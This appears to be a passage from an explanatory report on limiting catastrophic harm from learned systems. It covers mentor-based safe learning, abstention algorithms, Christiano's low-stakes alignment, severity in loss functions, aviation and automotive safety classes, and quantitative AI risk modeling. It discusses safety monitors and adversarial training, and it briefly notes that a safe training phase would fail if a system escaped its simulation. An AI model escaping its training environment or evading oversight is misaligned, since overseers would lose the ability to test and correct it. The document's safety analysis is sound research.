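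Some researchers supply that knowledge by giving the learner the exact safety rule at the start. Others give it a fallback policy that is safe by a known margin, together with a limit on how much harm one experiment can do. Suppose the permitted harm is 0.1 units per decision, the fallback causes 0.06, and an experiment can do at most 10 units of harm. The learner can then experiment about once in 250 decisions. If an experiment could do 10 million units of harm, the learner could experiment only about once in 250 million decisions. This approach therefore needs a limit on the harm from one experiment. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors have looked for guarantees that don't need one.

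### Asking a mentor

In the 2024 paper, the learner sees an input at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. The learner never sees the payoffs, since in practice people observe whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was.

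Regret here is the mentor's chance of completing all T steps without an irreversible error, minus the learner's chance. The aim is for total regret, not just average regret per step, to approach zero as T grows. The share of steps on which the learner asks for help should also approach zero.

To decide when to ask, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's policy is π and the payoff function is μ, then for any two inputs x and x′,

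|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is some fixed number. In other words, doing in one case what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If L is 1 and two cases are 0.001 apart, copying the answer from one to the other adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell first prove that this isn't enough. If the share of inputs on which a learner asks the mentor tends to zero, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1. In the worst case, then, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them, and L, in advance.

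The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. The safe action varies from section to section, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them and guesses wrong about half the time.

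For example, suppose a learner asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, which are divided into 10,000 sections, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the learner guesses on about 900,000 steps and guesses wrong on about 450,000. Each wrong guess has on average only a 1 in 40,000 risk of irreversible harm, but the learner has about a 1 in 75,000 chance of avoiding such harm throughout.

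The number of sections must be well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps, T. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would be so mild that the learner would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2) even if it were always wrong. The argument also needs a mentor whose policy follows no pattern, so that the right answer in one section is unrelated to those in neighboring sections.

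The positive result excludes such mentors by assuming that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn by ordinary standards. A class can meet this standard by having a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best possible learner. It can also meet the standard if the inputs aren't too concentrated in any one place and the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its policies can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "flag everything above a threshold" have an infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can flag the lower of two inputs and pass the higher.

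The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. At random steps it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree. At other steps it draws a policy according to the weights and follows it if the input is close enough to an earlier one for which the mentor chose the same action. If not, it asks the mentor. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how much risk each mistake adds.

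With n-dimensional inputs, regret over T steps is at most of the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, and the number of questions is of the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), times a logarithmic factor. For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks whenever the nearest suitable example is more than 0.0001 away, which happens about 100,000 times. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001 × L, so the total extra risk is at most about 1% if L is 1.

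The total risk can fall as the number of steps, T, rises. This is because the team sets the algorithm for a particular T in advance, and with a larger T the algorithm needs closer examples before it acts alone.

The guarantee compares the learner with its mentor, so if the mentor makes irreversible errors as often as detector B, a learner that matches it may too. The paper suggests that if no nearly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application.

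### Earning a reward as well

A learner that only has to avoid catastrophe can succeed without being useful. The 2025 paper therefore adds a reward and lets actions change the learner's situation permanently. It measures regret by comparing the learner's reward with the mentor's when both start in the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is correctly T − 1.

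The proof has three stages, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

A learner that sees the right answer after every decision can be converted into one that sees it after only about k of T decisions, chosen at random. The new one learns only from those decisions. If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes over k decisions, the new one makes at most (T/k) × R(k) on average over all T.

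Next, the learner asks for help whenever the nearest suitable example is further away than some distance ε. Each remaining mistake then adds a risk of at most L × ε, and so

total added risk ≤ L × ε × number of mistakes.

This is another form of the earlier bound, error rate times harm ceiling. A count of errors can bound the risk of catastrophe here because asking for help limits how much risk one error can add. If the learner makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, as A and B do, and the mentor is perfectly safe, keeping the total risk below 1% requires L × ε to be at most 1 in 100,000.

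In the last stage, Plaut and colleagues show that a learner with a small total added risk in every environment of this kind also earns nearly as much as the mentor. They split the lost reward into two parts, one from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions in those situations. If the total added risk is at most R, the lost reward is at most (T + 1) × R. Since R shrinks as T grows, the average loss per decision tends to zero.

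In the final theorem, both the lost reward and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and the range of the inputs. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many situations. Two earlier results, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, also covered irreversible situations but assumed a finite number of them, so the learner could ask about every one given enough time.

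They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to measure distances between situations perfectly, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem. They also assume that the learner can observe its whole situation and knows the class of policies. Finding the finite set of policies that stands in for the class also takes a lot of computation.

### Abstaining without a mentor

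A mentor may not be available, especially if a company deploys thousands of systems. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with a safe default. At each step the learner sees an input x and either abstains, which earns exactly 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Chow's rule for abstention assumes that the loss from an error is known, but here the learner can find it out only by committing, because it learns nothing when it abstains.

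The inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The point 0 stands for the most familiar input, and the distance ‖x‖ from it measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing is positive at 0 and changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Their first theorem concerns a careless start. Suppose that the inputs have such a heavy tail that the average of ‖x‖ is infinite, and that the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖. This reward is positive at 0 and changes at the permitted rate. A learner that always commits on the first step earns 1 − L‖x₁‖, when it could have had 0 by abstaining. Its regret on that step is therefore at least

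0 − (1 − L‖x₁‖) = L‖x₁‖ − 1.

The average of this quantity is L times infinity, minus 1, so it is infinite. Regret on later steps is never negative, so it cannot lower the total. The same argument works if the learner commits on the first step with some fixed probability, or if it abstains for a fixed number of steps and then commits regardless of the input. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, so they would fail in the same way. The theorem requires the average to be infinite, which means a tail index of 1 or less if unfamiliarity follows a power law.

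The second theorem shows that caution can also fail. Suppose every input x is at distance ‖x‖ = T, where T is the number of steps, and there are two equally likely worlds. In one, committing always earns 1. In the other, it earns 1 − L‖x‖ = 1 − LT, which is a loss because T is large enough that LT exceeds 1.

A learner that ever commits makes its first commitment with no evidence about which world it is in. With probability one half it is in the bad world and loses LT − 1, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. A learner that never commits has a one-half chance of being in the good world, where it gives up 1 unit on each of T steps, so its expected regret is T/2. Any strategy is a mixture of these two cases, so its regret is at least the smaller of the two numbers. Both grow linearly with T. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, they are 499.5 and 500.

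The algorithm explores only where the loss from a mistake is limited, within a trusted region of radius ln T around 0, and abstains everywhere else. It divides the region into small cubes and records the average reward from committing in each. It keeps committing in a cube until even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative, then abstains there permanently. Since the reward is positive at 0 and falls by at most L per unit of distance, the worst loss in the region is about L × ln T. With L equal to 1 and a million steps, that is about 14 units.

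Its regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ² describes the noise in the observed rewards. The second term is the price of abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. For any fixed distribution, the share of inputs outside the region tends to zero as T grows, but this can happen slowly. If the chance that ‖x‖ exceeds r is 1/r, about 7% of inputs fall outside the region when T is a million, and 3.6% when T is a trillion.

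The first term gets much worse with the number of dimensions, because the learner has to gather evidence separately in each cube. With a million steps, the trusted region contains about 2,800 cubes in one dimension and more than 10^16 in ten. Unless the inputs cluster, a learner in ten dimensions will hardly ever see two inputs from the same cube. The other two algorithms have the same weakness. The table gives the main term of each bound for a million steps, without constants or logarithms.

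| Dimensions | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell: share of steps on which the learner asks | 10% | 25% | 72% | 97% |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025): share of steps on which it asks, and lost reward per step | 3% | 10% | 53% | 93% |
| Liaw and Plaut: regret per step | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

The true bounds are looser than the table suggests. In one dimension, the logarithmic factor for Liaw and Plaut's algorithm is about 190 at a million steps, which raises the bound to about 1.9 units per step. A learner that always abstained would have a lower bound, since it loses at most 1 unit per step. At a billion steps, the algorithm's bound is about 0.43. An ordinary photograph has many thousands of dimensions, so the results would be useful for images only if the images could be described with far fewer.

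Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that the errors in their model are irreparable only for a given T, because a long enough run of good decisions would outweigh any loss. Since the model adds up losses, it fits an error that causes a very large loss better than one that ends the process. The algorithm needs to know L and the noise level, and the guarantee assumes that inputs don't drift over time.

### Low stakes and high stakes

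Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend (AI alignment), has proposed treating the two kinds of situation separately. In *Low-stakes alignment* he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

In his formal version, ρ is the most that a single decision can change the total value, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can respond. The goal is for the total value over T decisions to be within a constant times ρ × k × √T of what a well-behaved system would have achieved. Suppose k is 10 and T is a million, and ignore the constant. If a decision can do at most 10 units of damage, the permitted shortfall averages 0.1 units per decision. If it can do 10 million units, like detector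 B's worst error, the permitted shortfall averages 100,000 units per decision and the goal is meaningless. So ρ is a harm ceiling, and low stakes means that ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake.

Low stakes remove one of the main worries about certificates, that the cases in use may differ from the cases in the test. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but each bad decision does little harm, and retraining on the new cases corrects the behaviour. The remaining problem is finding a good objective to train on. Christiano argues for this from a known result that ordinary gradient training has regret of order √T when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, and for them he offers only informal reasons to expect something similar.

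Daniel Ziegler argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that a very intelligent system with any influence on the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions. People would therefore need to train it to be right every time, or almost every time.

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once. He measures a system by its probability of catastrophe and its reward if none occurs. During training, the developers can show any record of inputs and actions to a judge, who says whether it is catastrophic. The judge should call a record catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and the inputs were plausible. There is no time to consult the judge during use.

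With unlimited access to the judge, the developers could in principle search every possible environment for one where the system causes a catastrophe, add that case to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until they find none. This search is infeasible in practice, because even 100 yes-or-no observations have about 10^30 possible combinations. Christiano instead proposes adversarial training, in which a second system learns to find the failures. He says that this has serious problems and can't work on its own. If the second system stops finding failures, there may be none left, or it may have become too weak to find them.

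Christiano himself points out that low-stakes decisions can add up to disaster. Even if safeguards allow only small changes, the situation could still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. Limiting the damage from each decision doesn't protect people if they can't recognise the damage and retrain the system.

A commenter on the 2016 post observed that if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, the problem has no solution, because some environment will produce the catastrophe whatever the system does. Christiano's conditions avoid this by requiring a bad decision, but the standard then covers only catastrophes that the system could have been expected to prevent. *Online Learning 2*, a follow-up post by other researchers, gives conditions under which a learner can avoid catastrophes and calls them "very tricky to meet". One is a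 separate training phase in which failures do no harm, a condition that the post says would fail if the system escaped from its simulation.

In a later review of *Low-stakes alignment*, the reviewer judges from experience that existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes half, and doesn't expect anything close to a formal proof. Even if that judgement is correct, it doesn't help with a decision that can do irreversible damage before anyone retrains the system.

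### Assumptions in place of a ceiling

The two guarantees that use a mentor bound the probability of a catastrophe, not its severity. Probability can't exceed 1, so they need no ceiling on harm. They do assume that the mentor is nearly always safe and that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Liaw and Plaut don't use a mentor, but they assume there is a default that is always safe. Whether these assumptions are easier to defend than a harm ceiling depends on the application.

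A safe default is plausible for a program that approves payments, since it can leave a payment pending. It is less plausible in medicine, where giving no advice can also do severe harm, as in the cases that Wu and colleagues graded. A car on a motorway can't simply stop deciding either. If abstaining does some harm, the zero that Liaw and Plaut assign to it has to be replaced with an estimate.

A human mentor may be reliable enough where people already supervise the system, as when a surgeon stands by. But the mentor must be as reliable as the task demands. Showing that a person makes an irreversible error less than once in 100 million decisions would take as much testing as showing it for a machine, and a person can't make that many decisions in a lifetime.

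The assumption about similar inputs is the hardest to check. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would break the assumption, and the system would need an encoding that placed the two spots far apart. Somebody would have to know about the jump already to build that encoding. Tests away from the boundary would not reveal it, just as a million harmless tests can fail to reveal a rare disaster.

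## How should harm be written into the loss of a learned component?

A bound on harm requires a function that assigns an amount of harm to every decision, and most of the calculations so far started with one already given. Writing this function is hard for a learned component inside a larger machine, such as the pedestrian detector in a car, because the component only outputs a label and the harm comes later, from what the rest of the car does with it.

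### What the usual loss leaves out

The usual loss function has two inputs, the classifier's answer and the true answer. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that the cost to people may also depend on the case itself. A loss that expresses harm then has the form

L(x, h(x), y),

where x is the case, h(x) is the classifier's answer and y is the truth. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb ten metres ahead, and later misses one who is walking along the pavement 200 metres away. The label and the answer are the same both times, but the first miss may kill someone and the second probably won't matter.

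Engineers in transport have the same complaint. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group that included Airbus, Renault and the French railways, also uses the example of a pedestrian detector. It classes a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and a false detection as "solely major", since the car may brake hard for no reason. The usual loss counts each as one error. A cost matrix would weight those two mistakes differently, but it would still weight both of our missed pedestrians equally.

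Varshney counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. If we set the threshold at 100 units, detector A does no harm, and all of B's harm comes from its one costly error. Counting harmful errors would then be enough to tell the detectors apart, but someone would first have to grade every error by its cost.

He also warns that averages are a poor guide when a system makes few decisions. If a hospital uses detector B 1,000 times, its expected total harm is about 10,010 units, but the actual total will be either around 10 units (a 99.9% chance) or more than 10 million (a 0.1% chance).

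For this reason Varshney divides applications into two types. Lowering the average loss is enough for choosing which news story to show on a website, which involves billions of decisions with mild consequences. It isn't enough for medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where the consequences are serious and the decisions are often few. He put speech transcription in the low-stakes group, but eight years later Koenecke and colleagues found invented violence and false medical claims in Whisper's transcripts. The harm a transcript can do depends on who reads it, and a developer may not know that in advance.

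### Four ways to encode severity

Even if a team knows the harm L(x, h(x), y) of every decision, it still has to decide how to use those amounts. The table shows four options, with limits invented for the example.

| Option | Rule | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expected cost | Make the average of L as low as possible | 0.01 | about 10.01 |
| A frequency limit for each severity class | P(0 < L ≤ 1,000) ≤ 2 in 1,000 and P(L > 1,000) ≤ 1 in 100 million | Passes | Exceeds the second limit 100 times over |
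| A limit on the tail average | Average of L over the worst 1% of decisions ≤ 10 | 1, passes | about 1,001, fails |
| An outright ban | P(L > 1,000) = 0, enforced by a separate monitor | Nothing to prevent | Depends on the monitor |

Minimising expected harm correctly ranks A ahead of B, but it treats all harms as interchangeable. A detector that made a 10-unit error on every decision would have an expected harm of 10 and would rank slightly ahead of B. The ranking also depends on B's severe error appearing in the data.

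Frequency limits don't allow this kind of trade. B could eliminate all its ordinary errors and still fail. The limits are also easier to set, because nobody has to decide whether the worst error does 10 million or 20 million units of harm if both belong in the top class. But every error in the top class counts the same. A detector that did 10 billion units of harm once in 100 million decisions would pass, even though its expected harm of 100 units per decision is ten times B's.

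The limit on the tail average accounts for how bad the worst cases are, but at the 99% level it equals 100 times the expected harm for these detectors. A stricter level would concentrate on the disasters but leave less data. Training on the worst 0.01% of a million examples, for instance, leaves only 100 to learn from. If the harmful error isn't in the data, the tail average misses it, just as the ordinary average does.

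A ban can't work as part of the loss. A finite penalty for a forbidden outcome makes it expensive but still possible. With an infinite penalty, every classifier that has any chance of causing the outcome has an infinite expected loss, so the loss can no longer rank them. The ban therefore has to be a rule applied after the classifier has answered:

action taken = the proposed action if it is permitted in the current situation, and a safe default otherwise.

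Delseny and colleagues describe a design of this kind, in which a monitor checks a neural network that controls a machine and switches to a simpler, better-understood controller when it detects an error. Suppose such a monitor catches 99% of the cases in which B would make its catastrophic error, and that the safe default does no harm. B's catastrophes fall to one in 100 million decisions, and its expected harm falls from 10.01 to about 0.11. If the monitor also overrules one good decision in 1,000, doing 10 units of harm each time, that adds 0.01, which is as much harm as detector A does in total.

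The larger problem is that a monitor can block a forbidden action much more easily than it can catch a wrong prediction. A payment program can refuse any transfer above 1,000 units by reading the amount. But to catch the pedestrians a detector misses, a monitor would have to detect pedestrians itself. Delseny and colleagues note that engineers tend to use machine learning where no other method works as well, so an independent check is hard to build. A second learned model may fail on the same inputs as the first. Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs or unusual patterns of activity inside the network were, in their judgement, still a research topic with no guarantee of reliability.

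The options are compatible, and it probably makes sense to use several in different places. The training loss is a bad place to account for most of the severity. Delseny and colleagues point out that the choice of loss affects how much computing power training takes and how well the model performs on new data. If one example in a million counts a million times as much as the others, the result of training depends heavily on whether that example is in the data. It seems better to train for accurate probabilities, apply the costs when the system decides, as Elkan recommended, and make the worst actions unavailable to it by other means.

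### Severity classes in aviation

Aircraft regulators combine frequency limits with something close to a ban. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets out the limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers. The document sorts failure conditions, such as losing a particular function in flight, by their worst effects.

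| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

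The figure of one in a billion came from accident records and a rough guess. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate of accidents from system failures equally among them.

Each class of failure must be about 100 times as rare as the next less severe one. If the limits allowed the same expected harm in every class, a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a minor failure. The FAA doesn't claim this, and engineers don't add the classes together, so an aircraft with a catastrophic condition ten times too frequent doesn't become acceptable because its minor failures are rarer than required.

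Delseny and colleagues consider a definition of safety as low expected harm, like Varshney's, and note that it differs from the one in ARP4754A, an industry standard for developing aircraft systems. They want a definition that keeps the mathematical function but connects it to severity classes and can express requirements such as safety margins. Expected harm fits aviation practice poorly because engineers there assign severity before they design the system. The engineers ask what would happen if a function failed, choose its severity class, and use that class to decide how much backup equipment the system needs and how rigorously to develop it. A single average calculated at the end would come too late for those decisions and would not show which class the harm came from.

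The limits also come with a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, for example if the failure is dangerous only in conditions that are themselves extremely rare. It also warns that a calculation alone is usually not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too uncertain.

Suppose one wrong answer from a classifier could bring down an aircraft. If we treat the wrong answer as a single failure, the design would be unacceptable even with a perfect certificate of one error in a billion hours. The engineers would have to change the rest of the system so that the aircraft survives the error.

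The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the binding rule behind the guidance, added a limit on catastrophes caused by two failures, either of which could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The agency adopted it because hidden failures had contributed to accidents. A classifier's blind spot resembles a hidden failure in that it has no effect until a case triggers it, and ordinary use won't reveal it.

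### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

The car industry's standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, ISO 26262, separates three questions about each hazard:

- Severity, from S0 to S3: how badly could people be hurt? S3 covers fatal injuries.
- Exposure, from E0 to E4: how often is the car in a situation where the failure would be dangerous? E4 means more than about 10% of its operating time.
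- Controllability, from C0 to C3: could the driver or others avoid the harm? C3 means that fewer than 90% of them could.

The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level, a grade from A to D, with D the strictest. A hazard rated S3, E4 and C3 gets a D. Lowering any one rating by one step lowers the grade to C, and a second step lowers it to B. Hazards with low enough ratings need no special safety measures.

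The three ratings resemble the terms of an expected-harm calculation, with exposure and controllability as rough probabilities. But the result is a grade, which can't show that one D is 1,000 times as bad as another. Both of our detectors would probably get the same grade if they did the same job in the same car, because engineers rate the hazard, which is the same for both.

The standard does take the rest of the system into account. A false alarm that makes a car brake is less dangerous if the driver can override it. Controllability is worse without a driver, so the same detector may need a higher grade in a driverless taxi.

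ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, but a detector that misses a pedestrian may be working exactly as its developers built it. According to Delseny and colleagues, a separate standard on the safety of the intended function covers this gap. For automatic emergency braking, it suggests using road data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the system. Needless braking must then cause dangerous events less often than that. This separate limit determines how many kilometres of test driving the manufacturer needs.

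### Feeding error bounds into the analysis

If each class of failure has a permitted frequency, a bound on a classifier's error rate seems to be the number engineers need. Kaindl and Kramer point out that ISO 26262 doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a software failure. It assumes that careful enough development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Their proposal was meant to let the error bound serve as a failure probability for learned components, like the failure rates engineers already use for hardware.

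They meant bounds that use the training data, and they acknowledged that for neural networks these bounds were still wrong by orders of magnitude, although the bounds ranked models in roughly the right order. Delseny and colleagues discuss a classical bound on the gap between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in use, which grows with the complexity of the model. With a complexity of 100,000, which they consider typical of deep learning, getting the bound down to 1 in 100,000 takes about 10^15 examples. A test on about 300,000 fresh cases with no errors would certify an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

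Even a good bound on errors per decision must be converted to failures per hour before it can be compared with safety targets. Delseny and colleagues do this for a pedestrian detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. To meet aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion hours, the detector could miss only about one obstacle in 60 billion in the city.

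The conversion also depends on what counts as a decision. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so an error rate of one picture in 1,000 would mean 108 errors an hour. Most would last a thirtieth of a second and cause no harm. The dangerous errors are those that persist from picture to picture, and an error rate per picture doesn't show how often that happens.

Kaindl and Kramer suggest a cycle in which the team trains the classifier, computes the bound, and collects more data if the bound isn't good enough. They want the new data to include near misses and other unusual cases, and they note that this may break the assumption that training and use have the same distribution. Repeating the test also makes it more likely that a bad classifier will pass. If a team tests ten bad classifiers in a row at 95% confidence, each with fresh data, the chance that at least one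 passes can be as high as 40%, so the team has to allow for the number of attempts when it sets the confidence level.

If all this works, the engineers have a frequency for the hazard. They still have to decide which severity class its consequences belong in, and the same classifier error can have consequences in several classes.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, tried to measure how much an error matters to the rest of the car. They trained a planner, a program that predicts where the car will go over the next few seconds, on recordings of human driving. They then ran it twice on each scene, once with the true positions of the surrounding objects and once with the positions that a detector reported. The detector's score for the scene is

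Σ KL(p_t given the true objects ‖ p_t given the detected objects), summed over future moments t,

where p_t is the planner's probability distribution over the car's position at time t, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. If an error wouldn't change the plan, it costs nothing. A missed pedestrian on a distant pavement therefore scores close to zero, and one in the car's path can score very badly, without anybody writing a rule about distance.

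Philion and colleagues also looked for scenes in which their planner-based score and a standard accuracy score disagreed about which of two sets of detections was worse. They asked people to judge, and 79% of the judgements agreed with the planner-based score. This is decent evidence that the score reflects what people care about in driving, but not that it measures injuries.

The score measures how much the plan changes, which isn't the same as harm. Braking for an imaginary pedestrian may change the plan as much as failing to brake for a real one, although Delseny and colleagues put the two errors in different severity classes. The planner also learned from ordinary driving, with few emergencies, so its predictions are least reliable where the harm is greatest. Because the score depends on the planner, a manufacturer that updates the planner has to score the detector again, even if the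 detector hasn't changed.

In principle, a simulator could go further and calculate collisions and injuries. But Varshney and Alemzadeh say that machines such as cars and surgical robots have too many possible outcomes for people to list, let alone rate one by one for severity, so they suggest learning the severity from data. That approach again runs into the shortage of data on the worst outcomes.

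### Doubt about the costs

For simpler systems, with only two kinds of error, it's still hard to say how much worse one is than the other. Suppose a team believes that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. By Elkan's rule, the detector should flag a case when the chance of danger is at least:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold |
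|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 10,000 | about 0.01% |

If a case has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, the detector should flag it under the last two estimates and pass it under the first. No amount of test data would settle which is right, because the question is how much harm each kind of error does.

A team that is unsure of the cost ratio can average over the possibilities, since expected cost is an average anyway, but the resulting threshold depends on the unit of cost. Suppose the team gives equal weight to the three ratios in the table. If it measures costs in false alarms, the average cost of a miss is 3,700, and the threshold is about 0.03%. If it measures costs in misses, a false alarm costs 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, the average is 0.0037, and the threshold is about 0.37%. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 14, even though they come from the same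 three ratios. The team therefore has to decide which cost it is unsure about. If it knows what a false alarm costs in staff time but not how bad a miss would be, the first calculation is right, and its doubt is a reason for more caution.

### Whose costs?

Different people may also have different costs for the same decision. In Varshney's loan example, the lender wants to approve people who will repay and reject people who won't, which fits the usual loss, but the applicant wants approval either way. In the applicant's cost matrix, a rejection always has a cost and an approval never does, so correctly rejecting someone who would default costs the applicant more than wrongly approving them. This violates Elkan's condition that wrong decisions must cost more than right ones, and the classifier that minimises this loss approves everyone.

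Society may care about how the harm is distributed between groups, which no cost matrix can express, because it depends on the classifier's whole record and not on any one decision. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a separate limit, borrowed from a rule of thumb in American discrimination law:

expected harm to the protected group / expected harm to everyone else ≤ 5/4.

The protected group's expected harm per decision may be at most 1.25 times that of the rest of the population, so if the others face 0.01 units, the protected group may face at most 0.0125. A lender could meet this limit by treating the others worse. If the protected group faces 0.02 and the others face 0.01, raising the others' harm to 0.016 meets the limit without reducing anyone's harm.

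Even where everyone agrees that an outcome is terrible, societies differ in how much of it they accept. Varshney and Alemzadeh compare road traffic, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, with commercial aviation, which kills tens. They take the difference as a sign that the public's acceptance of risk is subjective. An engineer who based the penalty for a death on what people tolerate on the roads would get a very different loss from one who based it on aviation.

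### A bound on the wrong loss

Statistics can't repair a badly chosen loss. Let L be the loss the team wrote down and H the true harm. Whatever method the team uses, its test bounds the average of L, and

expected harm = average of L + average of (H − L).

The second term doesn't appear in the test, so more test cases make only the estimate of the first term more precise.

Even if L understates harm, a team that knows the true harm is never more than c times L can conclude that expected harm is at most c times the average of L. A team that might have understated its costs by up to a factor of ten can multiply its bound by ten, and the guarantee holds. If L assigns a cost of 10 to every miss by detector B, c would have to be a million. If L assigns zero cost to something harmful, no value of c is large enough.

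Training can amplify a mistake in the loss. Suppose a loss weights misses by day and by night equally, although a miss at night does ten times as much harm. Training will then replace two daytime misses with one at night. This lowers the loss, but if a daytime miss does one unit of harm, the true harm rises from 2 units to 10. The more freedom the training process has to trade one error for another, the more such exchanges it can make.

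### Risk in AI policy

The EU's AI Act defines risk by probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. Its definition allows multiplying them, which gives an expected harm, or looking them up in a table of classes, which gives limits similar to aviation's.

In practice the Act sorts AI systems mostly by use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and puts others, such as screening job applicants, in a high-risk class with extra duties. A low error rate doesn't take a screening program out of that class. This is sensible because an error rate is a poor measure of harm, but it means the Act makes its main distinctions without measuring probability or severity, although it is based on both.

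Some researchers want to calculate the risk explicitly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published by the non-profit SaferAI, argue that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the harm that might follow. Their own definition of risk has three factors:

risk = frequency of the triggering event × probability that the whole chain of events follows × harm if it does.

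They apply it mainly to criminals who use language models for cyberattacks, and measure harm in dollars. The frequency is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes in a year, and the probability comes from the steps an attack has to get through. They first estimate the risk without AI, then how much a model with a given score on a test of hacking skills would add. The harm here often comes from a model competently doing what its user asks, so a lower error rate could mean more harm.

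Murray and colleagues estimate severity without AI from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, which specialists then review. For the effect of AI, they ask experts how large the damage would be if a model could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. Because few people know both AI and the relevant kind of crime, Murray and colleagues also use language models as experts, after comparing the models' estimates with human ones. A simulation combines the estimates into a range for the total.

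They checked whether their reviewers were paying attention by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. This suggests that the specialist was paying attention, but the check covered probabilities and not damage estimates, and it doesn't show that the unaltered numbers were right. Murray and colleagues say that there is too little data on harm from AI to check such models against events. They make an exception for biological weapons, because the absence of recent attacks puts an upper limit on how frequent such attacks can be.

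The choice of scenarios can also leave out severity. Combining the lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possibilities, far too many to model. The smaller set that is modelled favours kinds of attack that have happened before, leaves out implausible ones, and includes a few new ones for variety. This is a reasonable way to estimate ordinary damage, but the scenarios it is most likely to drop are disasters without precedent.

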